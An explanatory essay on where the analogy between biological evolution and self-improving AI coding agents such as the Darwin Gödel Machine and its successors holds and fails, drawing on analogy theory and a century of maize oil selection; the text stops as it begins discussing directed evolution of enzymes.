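# Where the analogy between biological evolution and self-improving AI breaks down

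## What the comparison with evolution claims

Evolutionary search is a computer science method modeled on biological evolution. A program makes variations on a candidate solution, scores each one, builds on some of them, and repeats. Computer scientists have long used the method to design things like neural networks and walking robots. In the mid-2020s, several research groups applied it to AI agents. In this case, the candidate is a program that writes new versions of itself.

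The people who build self-improving AI systems often describe them as a form of Darwinian evolution. Some also argue that because these systems work like evolution, they can do what evolution did on Earth. Similar reasoning can also lead to pessimistic conclusions. Whether any of these arguments is sound depends on the details of both processes.

### What natural selection requires

Natural selection is change in a population caused by heritable differences that affect how many offspring individuals leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. If their pups inherit the long legs, the next generation contains a larger share of long-legged wolves, and over many generations the trait spreads.

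The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set them out, they are:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
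3. Heredity: parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

Fitness in biology means expected reproductive success. It has nothing to do with strength or quality except where those lead to more offspring.

These conditions are general. Lewontin pointed out that they don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either: two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. They also don't specify why some individuals reproduce more. A pigeon breeder who chooses which birds mate produces a change that fits all three conditions, and biologists call this artificial selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on this generality when he applies the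 conditions to AI. AI agents differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more widely than others.

A short piece of mathematics shows what the conditions deliver. Suppose a population contains several types, where type $n$ has share $x_n$, fitness $f_n$ and some measurable trait $z_n$. Write $\langle f \rangle$ for average fitness. The Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives as a starting point, gives the change in the average trait over one generation:

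$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\langle f \rangle}, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

Here $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}} = x_n f_n / \langle f \rangle$ is the share of type $n$ after selection, and $z'_n$ is the average trait among that type's offspring. The covariance measures selection. If individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, the average goes up. The sum measures how offspring differ from their parents, which in biology is mostly due to mutation.

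If the trait is fitness itself and offspring copy their parents exactly, the sum vanishes and average fitness rises by $\mathrm{Var}(f)/\langle f \rangle$. For example, if half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2, the variance is 1, and the next generation averages 2.5. The gains stop when only the fittest type remains. If offspring can mutate, average fitness can fall, because most mutations are harmful.

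The equation doesn't specify what determines $f$, which could be a drought or a programming test. The gap between $z'_n$ and $z_n$ could likewise come from copying errors or from deliberate rewriting. The same mathematics can therefore cover wolves and software, but it alone is not enough to predict much about what either will produce. Lewontin claimed that a population meeting his conditions will undergo evolutionary change. Even this has exceptions, since selection can hold several variants in a stable balance. Evolutionary change also need not lead to continuing invention. In the broth, the faster strain takes over, and the process then ends unless mutation supplies something new.

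### Self-improving agents and open-endedness

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose and computer code. On its own it only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is code that passes it instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and controls when it retries. A self-improving agent edits its own code, prompts or tools. Usually only the scaffold changes and the language model stays the same.

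Developers running an evolutionary search over such agents usually compare them using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score, such as a test suite, a checking program or another model acting as judge. In engineered search, "fitness" means this score, or the resources a candidate receives because of it, since these determine which candidates the program builds on. Many systems also keep an archive of past candidates from which the program draws new parents. A lineage is a candidate together with its line of descendants, and a run is one complete execution of the search, from starting candidate to stopping point. The search space is the set of candidates that the search can produce, given how the developer set up the problem.

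Open-endedness is harder to define, but it roughly means the capacity of a process to keep producing new and significant things without a final goal. The idea comes from artificial life. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that this field set out to reproduce the unbounded novelty of biological evolution inside a computer. *Hyperagents* (2026) defines open-endedness as continual invention of artifacts that are new, interesting and increasingly complex. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes the lack of consensus on a definition and does not require rising complexity. It counts a system as open-ended if it keeps generating novel structures or behaviours and never settles into a fixed state or a cycle. A process could meet one definition but not the other, so a claim that evolution and an AI system are both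 open-ended may use the word in two different senses.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold and keeps an archive of earlier versions. Its name makes the comparison with biology explicit, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that their approach "mirrors biological evolution". They compare the agent's code edits with mutation, the archive with the preservation of genetic diversity, and benchmark testing with natural selection. In their main experiment, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. They call the system a significant step along a path towards "endless innovation". Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the system, writes in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, of AI that can "learn and innovate forever".

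An experimental rise from 20% to 50% on a fixed test doesn't by itself show that an AI can keep improving itself forever. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. Much of the support for the prediction of endless improvement comes from the comparison with evolution.

### Three arguments that rely on the comparison

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the hopeful version goes like this. Call it the endless-innovation argument.

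1. Biological evolution has kept producing new and significant things without aiming at any goal.
2. Self-rewriting AI systems work the way evolution works.
3. Therefore these systems can also keep producing new and significant things without end.

Jeff Clune, also a senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine work, made an influential argument close to this one in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposed building algorithms that would themselves produce general AI. One of his reasons was that evolution, a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", had started from simple replicators and produced the human mind. He called this an existence proof. An existence proof establishes that some process of a given kind can succeed, but not that a particular one will, and Clune acknowledged this when he wrote that evolution succeeded in combination with the right conditions. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended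 Intelligence* (2026) uses the same phrase for a narrower point, that long-run novelty doesn't require direct optimization of a fixed short-term measure.

The first premise draws heavily on the work of Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who have argued that ambitious discoveries rarely come from aiming at them. *Abandoning objectives*, their 2011 paper, is about evolution through novelty alone. Clune repeats one of their examples. Suppose an experimenter wanted to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria and kept whichever bacteria did best on an IQ test. All of them would score zero, so the test would give no guidance until something with roughly the mind of a child already existed. Clune adds a worse case, in which the score misleads the search and it gets stuck on a poor solution that scores better than similar ones. His example from technology is the microwave oven,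 which came from research on radar and would not have come from rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster.

If objectives are such an obstacle, a search without one looks attractive. *Genesis* (2026), for instance, presents itself as a platform for studying open-ended evolution "without fitness functions". The hidden-objective argument is a reply to claims of this sort:

1. Nobody set a goal for biological evolution, yet it consistently favours whatever reproduces more.
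2. To favour one outcome consistently is to have an objective, whether or not anyone intended it.
3. A search that claims to have no objective also favours some candidates over others.
4. Therefore that search has an objective too.

Hendrycks makes claims close to the first two premises. He writes that AIs, like lions and parasitic flukes, need not intend to maximize their fitness, though evolutionary pressure can make them behave as if they did. He draws a different conclusion, about AI systems that spread at human expense. The argument in this section depends mostly on the second premise, and whether that premise is true depends on what "objective" means.

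Then there is the time argument, which uses the comparison to lower expectations:

1. Evolution produced complex organisms and minds only with huge populations and over billions of years.
2. Engineered runs work the way evolution works, but with far fewer candidates and far less time.
3. Therefore short engineered runs cannot match what evolution produced.

Clune accepts something like the first premise, saying that natural evolution required "unfathomable amounts of computation", but he doesn't draw the conclusion. He sees a research problem instead, which is to work out which features made evolution succeed and then build a process that has them but needs less computation. Hendrycks replies that the number of generations matters, not absolute time, and that software can pass through a generation very quickly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) replies that natural selection can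 be extremely slow when the better-adapted lineage starts out rare, whereas a system that directs its own variation can adapt faster if it learns well enough.

The endless-innovation argument depends on engineered search being like evolution. The usual reply to the time argument is that engineered search is unlike evolution, because a language model can propose sensible changes while mutation is blind. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true. Anyone who makes both has to show that the endless-innovation argument doesn't depend on any feature of evolution that they say engineered search lacks.

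### How to test an analogy

All three arguments have the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives for arguments from analogy. The premises are that a source, here biological evolution, resembles a target, here engineered search, in certain known ways, and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature too, or something like it. The premises give the conclusion some support but don't guarantee it, except in special cases such as two physical systems that obey equations of the same form.

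In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed laying out an argument by analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The known similarities form the positive analogy, and the known differences form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy contains whatever is true of the source but still unsettled for the target, which always includes the argument's conclusion at the start. (The economist John Maynard Keynes had discussed analogy in similar terms in 1921.) Hesse also distinguished horizontal relations, which are resemblances between source and target, from vertical relations, which are connections, often causal, between features in the same column.

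Counting similarities and differences doesn't show whether an analogy holds, because many of them have no bearing on its conclusion. Hesse proposed a stricter rule, that an analogy fails if the target lacks an essential property of the source. The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* objects that no property is essential in general: "What counts as essential should vary with the analogical argument." The philosopher Paul Bartha instead asks what connects the source's known features to the further feature that the analogy infers for the target, and whether the target lacks anything this connection requires. If it does, he calls the difference a critical disanalogy.

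For example, an analogy with flowing fluid helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. Heat flows from hot to cold much as water flows from high pressure to low, and in both cases a larger difference drives a faster flow. But friction produces heat, so heat is not conserved as a fluid is. Hesse thought this discovery made the analogy unacceptable.

Someone might have drawn two conclusions from comparing heat to a fluid. The first is that doubling the thickness of a wall halves the heat passing through it, just as doubling the length of a narrow pipe halves the flow for a given pressure difference. This is correct, because ordinary conduction through a wall neither creates nor destroys heat. The second is that a block of metal can give off only as much heat as it has absorbed, just as a tank can release only the water put into it. This is wrong, because drilling into the block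 keeps producing heat. Heat differs from a fluid in that it can be created, but this affects only the second conclusion.

A difference between evolution and engineered search matters to an argument only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. The endless-innovation argument therefore depends on what made evolution so inventive. Lewontin's three conditions can't fully explain this, since the bacteria in the broth satisfy them. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* points to reusable building blocks and their recombination. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* credits the number of possible organisms, together with dynamics that stay far from equilibrium. Clune emphasizes changing surroundings. He thinks attempts to get an explosion of complexity from competing agents in artificial worlds failed because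 the non-living part of those worlds stayed fixed.

These explanations could all be partly right, but each rests on a different difference between evolution and AI. If the size of the search space matters most, the Darwin Gödel Machine looks well placed, because its agents are written in Python, which can express any computable process. If changing surroundings matter most, a fixed benchmark is a serious worry. The question is hard to settle from biology alone because, as the biologist John Maynard Smith said in a remark Clune quotes, "we have been able to study only one evolving system".

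Critics of the analogy can read too much into differences, just as enthusiasts can with similarities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares work on self-improving AI with attempts to create self-sustaining life in the laboratory. A living system would keep evolving without scientists continually redesigning it, and the essay calls improving components under human direction "a radically different achievement". That difference is clearly relevant to claims about AI that improves without help, but less obviously relevant to how much a supervised search can discover.

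Harris names two of the most important differences. The first is that mutations to genomes are small and random, while AI redesign can be large and directed. The second is that people decide which AI systems receive computing power. The table adds three more and lists the arguments each difference could affect.

| Difference | Biological evolution | Engineered search | Arguments it could affect |
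|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which lineages continue | Nobody; organisms survive and reproduce in their environment, or fail to | Developers, who write the selection rule and supply the computing power | Endless-innovation, hidden-objective |
| Which runs people hear about | One history of life, which biologists study from inside it | The runs that developers choose to report | Endless-innovation |
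| What counts as success | Leaving offspring | A score from an evaluator, often on a fixed benchmark | Hidden-objective, endless-innovation |
| Where new variants come from | Mostly small, random mutations and their recombination | Edits that a language model proposes, often after it reads records of earlier failures | Time, endless-innovation |
| How many candidates and generations | Huge populations over billions of years | Small budgets; about two weeks and 80 rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run | Time |

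## What evolves and what stays fixed in a self-rewriting agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is partly named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves what its designers want. Such proofs are out of reach for real software. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says that the practical successors substitute evaluation for proof. In the DGM, an agent changes its own code, the system tests the modified agent on programming problems, and the score affects how often later agents descend from it.

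Replacing proof with testing brings the design closer to biology, since mutations don't come with proofs either. But the agent now needs a lot of surrounding machinery to choose parents, suggest changes, run tests and store the results. The agent can't rewrite most of this machinery. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the search starts from `DGM_outer.py`, and the initial agent has a separate file, `coding_agent.py`.

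### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive begins with a single, deliberately simple agent. In the SWE-bench experiment, this agent runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The search runs for 80 iterations and generates one new agent in each.

An iteration starts with the choice of a parent. Suppose an agent has solved a fraction $\alpha$ of its test tasks and has $n$ working children, meaning children that can still edit code. Its weight is

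$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the archive. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1 and passes through 0.5 when the agent solves half its tasks. The second factor shrinks as the agent has more working children.

Suppose an archive has only two agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.100. The second solves 20% and has no working children, so its weight is 1/(1 + e³) × 1 = 0.047. The program picks the first about 68% of the time and the second about 32%. If neither had children, it would pick the first about 91% of the time. With ten working children, the first agent's weight would fall to 0.045, slightly below the second's.

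This rule is odd by biological standards, because fitness in biology means leaving many offspring, while in the DGM each working child makes an agent less likely to be chosen again. Zhang and colleagues chose the rule so that the search would keep trying good agents it had seldom used. The DGM also never removes agents from its archive. Any agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of selection, so the program can return in iteration 79 to a version from iteration 3.

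The next step is diagnosis. On SWE-bench, the program first decides what the edit should be about, using a procedure that *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes in detail:

1. If at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended with an empty patch (no code change at all), there is a 25% chance that the goal is to fix empty patches.
2. Otherwise, there is a 25% chance that the goal is to deal with randomness in the agent's behaviour.
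3. Otherwise, if the parent failed a task after running out of room for text in the model's input, there is a 25% chance that the goal is to fix that.
4. Otherwise, the program picks one of the parent's unsolved tasks at random.

When the conditions in steps 1 and 3 both hold, the program picks one of the three ready-made goals 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). When neither holds, only the second goal is available, and the program picks it 25% of the time. A sizeable share of the edits therefore address problems the developers chose in advance. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the program always picks a task.

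When the program picks a task, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the record of its attempt and its proposed solution. It also reads the hidden tests and their results, which the agent never sees while working on the task. The prompt calls for one improvement that would help with programming in general, which o1 writes up as an ordinary software request. Because o1 has access to the hidden tests, solutions could leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

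The parent then makes the requested change to a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child. Several edits in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent were mundane. One made the agent retry, up to three attempts in total, if its patch was empty or changed only test files. Another let the viewing tool show selected lines instead of a whole file. The next let the agent replace a specific piece of text without overwriting the rest of the file. Each edit builds on the code left by earlier ones, and descendants inherit all of it.

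Every child first attempts 10 tasks, mostly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. On SWE-bench, a child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more. Testing in stages saves money on weak agents but makes some scores less reliable than others. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, the standard error is roughly 6.5 percentage points after 60 tasks and 3.5 after all 200.

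Finally, the child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent. Beyond that, its score matters only when the program next chooses parents. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that did worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### What the 2025 experiments found

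Scores rose from 20.0% for the initial agent to 50.0% for the best agent on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Of the children generated on SWE-bench, 51.3% could still edit code, and the program discarded the rest. Later systems have scored far higher, so the more lasting results are those of the ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributed. The Polyglot scores in the ablations come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the initial agent scored 14.0%.

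| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement: the initial agent edits every descendant | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive nearly eliminates progress, but the version without it is a weak baseline because it has to continue from its newest working agent even when that agent is worse than the one before, which few engineers would do. The greedy version, which always branches from the current best agent, is a better test of whether branching from other agents helps. It scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench, which supports the idea that mediocre agents can be useful ancestors.

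The greedy version imitates an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). In its own experiment, SICA went from 17% to 53% on a random SWE-bench subset, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). This doesn't contradict the ablation, because the tasks and setup were different, but it suggests that greedy selection can exceed 39.7%.

The version without self-improvement, whose editor never changes, still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two thirds of what the full system gained. Most of the improvement therefore seems not to require an agent that gets better at editing itself. The full system gained 11 points more, which is evidence that getting better at editing helps, but luck could account for some of that difference because the released logs contain only one SWE-bench run of each version.

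Some of the evolved improvements also work outside the conditions that produced them. When Zhang and colleagues switched the underlying model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score, though it had never trained on those tasks. This makes leaked test answers an unlikely explanation for the gains. The benefit varied a lot. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

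### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The DGM's selection rule assumes that an agent with a higher score will also be a better parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's score only weakly predicted its success as a parent. After a run had finished, they measured the correlation between agents' scores and the best scores among their descendants, weighting each agent by its number of test results. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none.

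Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its clade. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, such as the mammals, and the biologist Julian Huxley used the idea to describe evolutionary history. The quantity that matters in the HGM is clade metaproductivity, or CMP. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

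where $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ when the run ends and $U(a')$ is the true success rate of an agent in it. This is the expected score of the best agent that the lineage will contain. The search can't calculate it, because most of those agents don't exist yet. It uses an estimate instead, which pools every test result from the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}$$

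Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 3 each. Agent B passes 4, and its two children pass 6 and 7. The DGM's formula favours A, because A has the higher score and both agents have two children. The HGM's estimate is 12/30 (40%) for A and 17/30 (57%) for B, so it favours B.

For each agent, the HGM draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the clade's passes and failures, and it edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has few test results, so lineages with little testing still have a chance of being chosen. As the budget runs down, the program narrows all the distributions, so it more often chooses the agents with the highest estimates.

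The HGM also separates testing from reproduction. In the DGM, a new agent that passes the first check attempts a whole block of tasks, even if it is doing badly. The HGM runs one task at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

The clade estimate predicted descendants' success much better than the DGM's score did, with weighted correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. The comparison is not entirely even, because the HGM's estimate uses results from an agent's relatives, while the DGM's score uses only the agent's own. Wang and colleagues reduced the circularity of predicting descendants' success from relatives' results by leaving out the branch that contained the best descendant. Without weighting, the correlations on SWE-bench were much closer,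 at 0.512 for the clade estimate and 0.406 for the DGM's score.

The final scores weakly support the same conclusion. From the same starting agent and with 800 tests each, the HGM reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks (34 solved) and the DGM reached 53.3% (32 solved). A larger HGM run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version that people have checked for solvability, improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. This is stronger evidence that the HGM works, but there is no DGM run to compare it with.

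Wang and colleagues also proved that a search with access to the exact CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, assuming, among other things, that tests are repeatable and that only the last agent's score matters. HGM only estimates CMP, so the theorem is a reason to target CMP but doesn't guarantee that HGM will behave optimally.

The HGM can revive any ancestor to produce another offspring if its descendants turned out well, because the archive keeps a complete copy of it. Although the names come from biology, natural selection can't bring back an animal to have another offspring a thousand generations later. Animal breeding is closer, since dairy breeders rank bulls by how much milk their daughters produce.

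*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the scaffold as the genotype, the information that offspring inherit, and the agent's behaviour on tests as the phenotype, the traits that result. The system can show an agent a record of how a member of another lineage handled the same task. The agent then works out what it could use and rewrites its own code accordingly. The paper calls this hybridization, although the system doesn't splice code from two parents. The best agent scored 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks with this step and 74.6% without it.

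### Making the editor editable

In the DGM, an agent that becomes better at programming also becomes better at editing itself, because both tasks are programming. This doesn't hold for other kinds of work. *Hyperagents* gives the example of poetry, where writing better poems wouldn't make an agent better at changing its own code. The DGM's diagnosis step also makes self-improvement harder outside programming, because people designed it for programming benchmarks and the agent can't change it.

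The system in that paper, DGM-Hyperagents or DGM-H, combines two agents in one program. A task agent solves the problems, and a meta agent edits the program, including its own code. DGM-H drops the fixed diagnosis by o1 and the ready-made goals. The first meta agent gets little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and it can look at earlier agents and their results.

One experiment asked agents to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The median accuracy of DGM-H's best agents rose from 0 to 0.710. The initial agent scored 0 because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to do that. The original DGM stayed at 0, but reached 0.590 once the researchers rewrote its diagnosis step for the new task. On a second task, designing rewards to train a simulated robot, DGM-H scored 0.372 and the adapted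 DGM 0.348. Neither difference was statistically significant, but DGM-H didn't need a person to rewrite its diagnosis step for each task.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the editing process itself had improved. Agents from these runs were moved to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and each meta agent made edits for 50 iterations without changing itself. The initial meta agent typically produced no improvement. An evolved meta agent, starting from the same initial task agent, raised the test score by 0.620. Moving over only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. During the earlier runs, the meta agents had added a memory for lessons from past edits and a tool for tracking scores without being asked. Biologists would compare this to a change in evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation.

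The agents mostly had no control over how parents were chosen. In one side experiment, *Hyperagents* let them rewrite the selection rule, starting from random choice. They soon arrived at known methods, such as giving a bonus to candidates that the search had rarely tried. The average test score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. These differences weren't statistically significant. The experiment shows that agents can rewrite the selection rule, but not that they do it better than people.

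The researchers changed the rule for selecting parents themselves, from outside the search. The original sigmoid has its midpoint at 50%, which works poorly once many agents score well. An agent at 90% gets 0.98 from the curve and one at 70% gets 0.88, so the better agent has little advantage. DGM-H sets the midpoint to the average of the three highest scores. If that average is 90%, the same two agents get 0.50 and 0.12, and the better one is about four times as likely to become a parent, other things being equal. This kept selection effective as scores rose.

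The tasks, the underlying language models and the scoring method stayed fixed in all the experiments in *Hyperagents*, and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main ones. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the scoring never changed. This plateau doesn't refute the endless-innovation argument, but it isn't what one would expect if the argument's conclusion were true.

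### Where the boundary lies

*Hyperagents* points out that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware or its objective. Organisms have one too, since no mutation can alter the laws of chemistry, but they differ from self-improving AI in how much lies inside the boundary. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the DGM's agent code and archive as changeable, and its model calls, code repositories and evaluation feedback as outside resources. If those resources stay fixed and the process can access them by ordinary computation, one unchanging program could simulate the entire search, including the self-edits. That program might still produce new things indefinitely, but rewriting code doesn't by itself let the system solve problems that no program with the same resources could solve.

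The most important fixed resource is probably the language model. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model than the DGM's, and their starting agent solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks before any evolution. The DGM's best agent solved 50.0% after 80 iterations. The task sets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that replacing the model can matter as much as evolving everything around it. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that retrain their own models, but they left this to future work. In organisms, by contrast, the machinery that reads genes and builds a body is itself largely a product of genes, and it evolves too.

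Researchers are trying to reduce what stays fixed in other ways. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as evolving a reviewer agent together with the coding agent. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can choose which changes to carry forward without benchmarking each candidate. In the table, "agents" means the agents inside the search, and "developers" means the people who set it up.

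| Component | Nearest biological counterpart | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: prompts, tools and workflow | Genome | Agents |
| Choosing what to edit | No close counterpart; mutations don't respond to a diagnosis | Developers in the DGM; agents in DGM-H |
| Making the edit | Mutation, and the inherited machinery that copies and repairs DNA | Agents, except in versions with a fixed editor |
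| Language model | Cellular machinery that reads genes and builds the body | Developers |
| Benchmark tasks | Environment, which organisms partly shape | Developers |
| Evaluator | None; organisms survive and reproduce without a judge | Developers; partly agents in the Red Queen Gödel Machine |
| Parent selection | Differences in survival and reproduction | Developers; agents in one DGM-H side experiment |
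| Check that a child works | Viability and fertility | Developers |
| Archive | Living population, plus dormant seeds that can still germinate | The search program adds working children; developers set the rule for entry |
| Number of iterations | None; evolution has no planned stopping point | Developers |

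## Who decides which lineages continue

Under natural selection, a lineage continues by leaving offspring that leave offspring of their own. Nobody ranks the wolves in Darwin's example, and there is no separate step in which the faster ones are chosen to breed.

In an engineered search, an agent's performance leads to descendants only through a selection rule that developers write. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program uses the developers' formula to turn each agent's test score into a chance of being selected to produce a child. An agent that solves half its test tasks has a child only if the program selects it while someone is still paying for the computing. If the developers had written a different formula, other agents would have had descendants.

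Developers also control the run as a whole. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run stopped after 80 iterations because its developers had planned 80, not because the agents had died out. If a run goes badly, developers can restart it from the same initial agent, roll it back to an earlier point, or change the selection rule halfway through. They can also revive a lineage from the archive, whereas in nature an extinct species doesn't return even if the climate later changes to suit it.

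None of this shows that selection by people is weaker or less inventive than natural selection. Plants and molecules are two good places to check, because people have taken control of their reproduction and kept careful records of the results.

### A century of selecting maize

In 1896, C.G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. He divided one variety, Burr's White, into four strains: high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. In each generation, the researchers analysed kernels from individual ears and bred only from about the best fifth, most recently 12 ears out of 60. Dudley (2007) reports in *From Means to QTL* that the high-oil strain had gone through 106 generations of selection by 2005.

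The founding corn variety had an average oil content of 4.70%. Ten generations of selection for high oil raised it to 7.37%, according to Smith (1908), in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*. By generation 100 it had reached 22.4% in the trials Dudley describes. In the low-oil strain, oil content fell so close to zero that researchers could no longer measure it accurately, which is why they stopped, according to a Macmillan textbook. Both strains ended up far outside the range of the original plants.

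Choosing among existing plants can produce a plant unlike any of them because many genes affect oil content. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* puts the number of gene regions at 50 or more, none of which accounts for more than 2% of the difference between the high and low strains. Dudley estimates that the oil-raising variants were fairly rare at the start, at frequencies of about 20 to 25%.

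Suppose there are exactly 50 such genes with equal effects, each plant carries two copies of each, and 20% of all copies raise oil. An average plant then has 20 oil-raising copies out of 100. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. A plant with all 100 would be 20 standard deviations above the average, so no real field of founders would contain one. Selection and interbreeding can still assemble something close to it over many generations. (Dudley thinks that interactions between genes probably helped too, and other researchers argue that new mutations were necessary.)

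The Illinois researchers used several of the powers that AI developers have. After 48 generations, they started new strains from the existing ones and selected them in the opposite direction to test whether the useful variation had run out, and found that it hadn't. Seven generations later, they reversed the direction of selection again in one of these new strains. They also changed the growing conditions by adding nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, after which the high-protein strain's gains rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams of protein per kilogram in each generation.

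When researchers first grew several generations side by side, they had to begin with generation 65 of the original strains because they had no seed from earlier ones. Breeders who store seed have a partial archive, but unlike a file, seed has to stay alive.

The experiment also had effects that nobody selected for. Between generations 65 and 100 of the high-oil strain, oil rose from 16.1% to 22.4% of the kernel, while starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. Starch lost 9.9 percentage points and oil and protein together gained only 7.3, so the extra oil and protein didn't fully replace the starch. Natural selection also still operated, because the breeders could choose only among plants that were able to grow. The low-protein strain stopped responding to the breeders' selection, presumably because its seeds had reached the minimum protein they need to be viable, as *Understanding and using quantitative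 genetic variation* suggests.

So selection by people can change a trait a great deal in a chosen direction. In this experiment, it produced maize kernels with nearly five times as much oil, which is not an invention in the sense that an eye or a wing is. But a hundred generations would also be very few for natural selection to produce an eye or a wing, so the experiment can't show that selection by people is incapable of such inventions.

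It also doesn't show that a given change needs a given number of generations. A Chinese breeding programme raised maize oil content from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles of selection, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*. The Illinois high-oil strain was at 16.1% in generation 65. The comparison is rough because the Chinese programme started from a different population, made by combining 12 inbred lines, and a cycle may not be the same as a generation.

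### Breeding enzymes

Directed evolution applies the breeder's method to enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing it. In a talk that MIT News reported, she compared her role to that of a breeder, except that she chose which molecules, rather than which animals, would reproduce.

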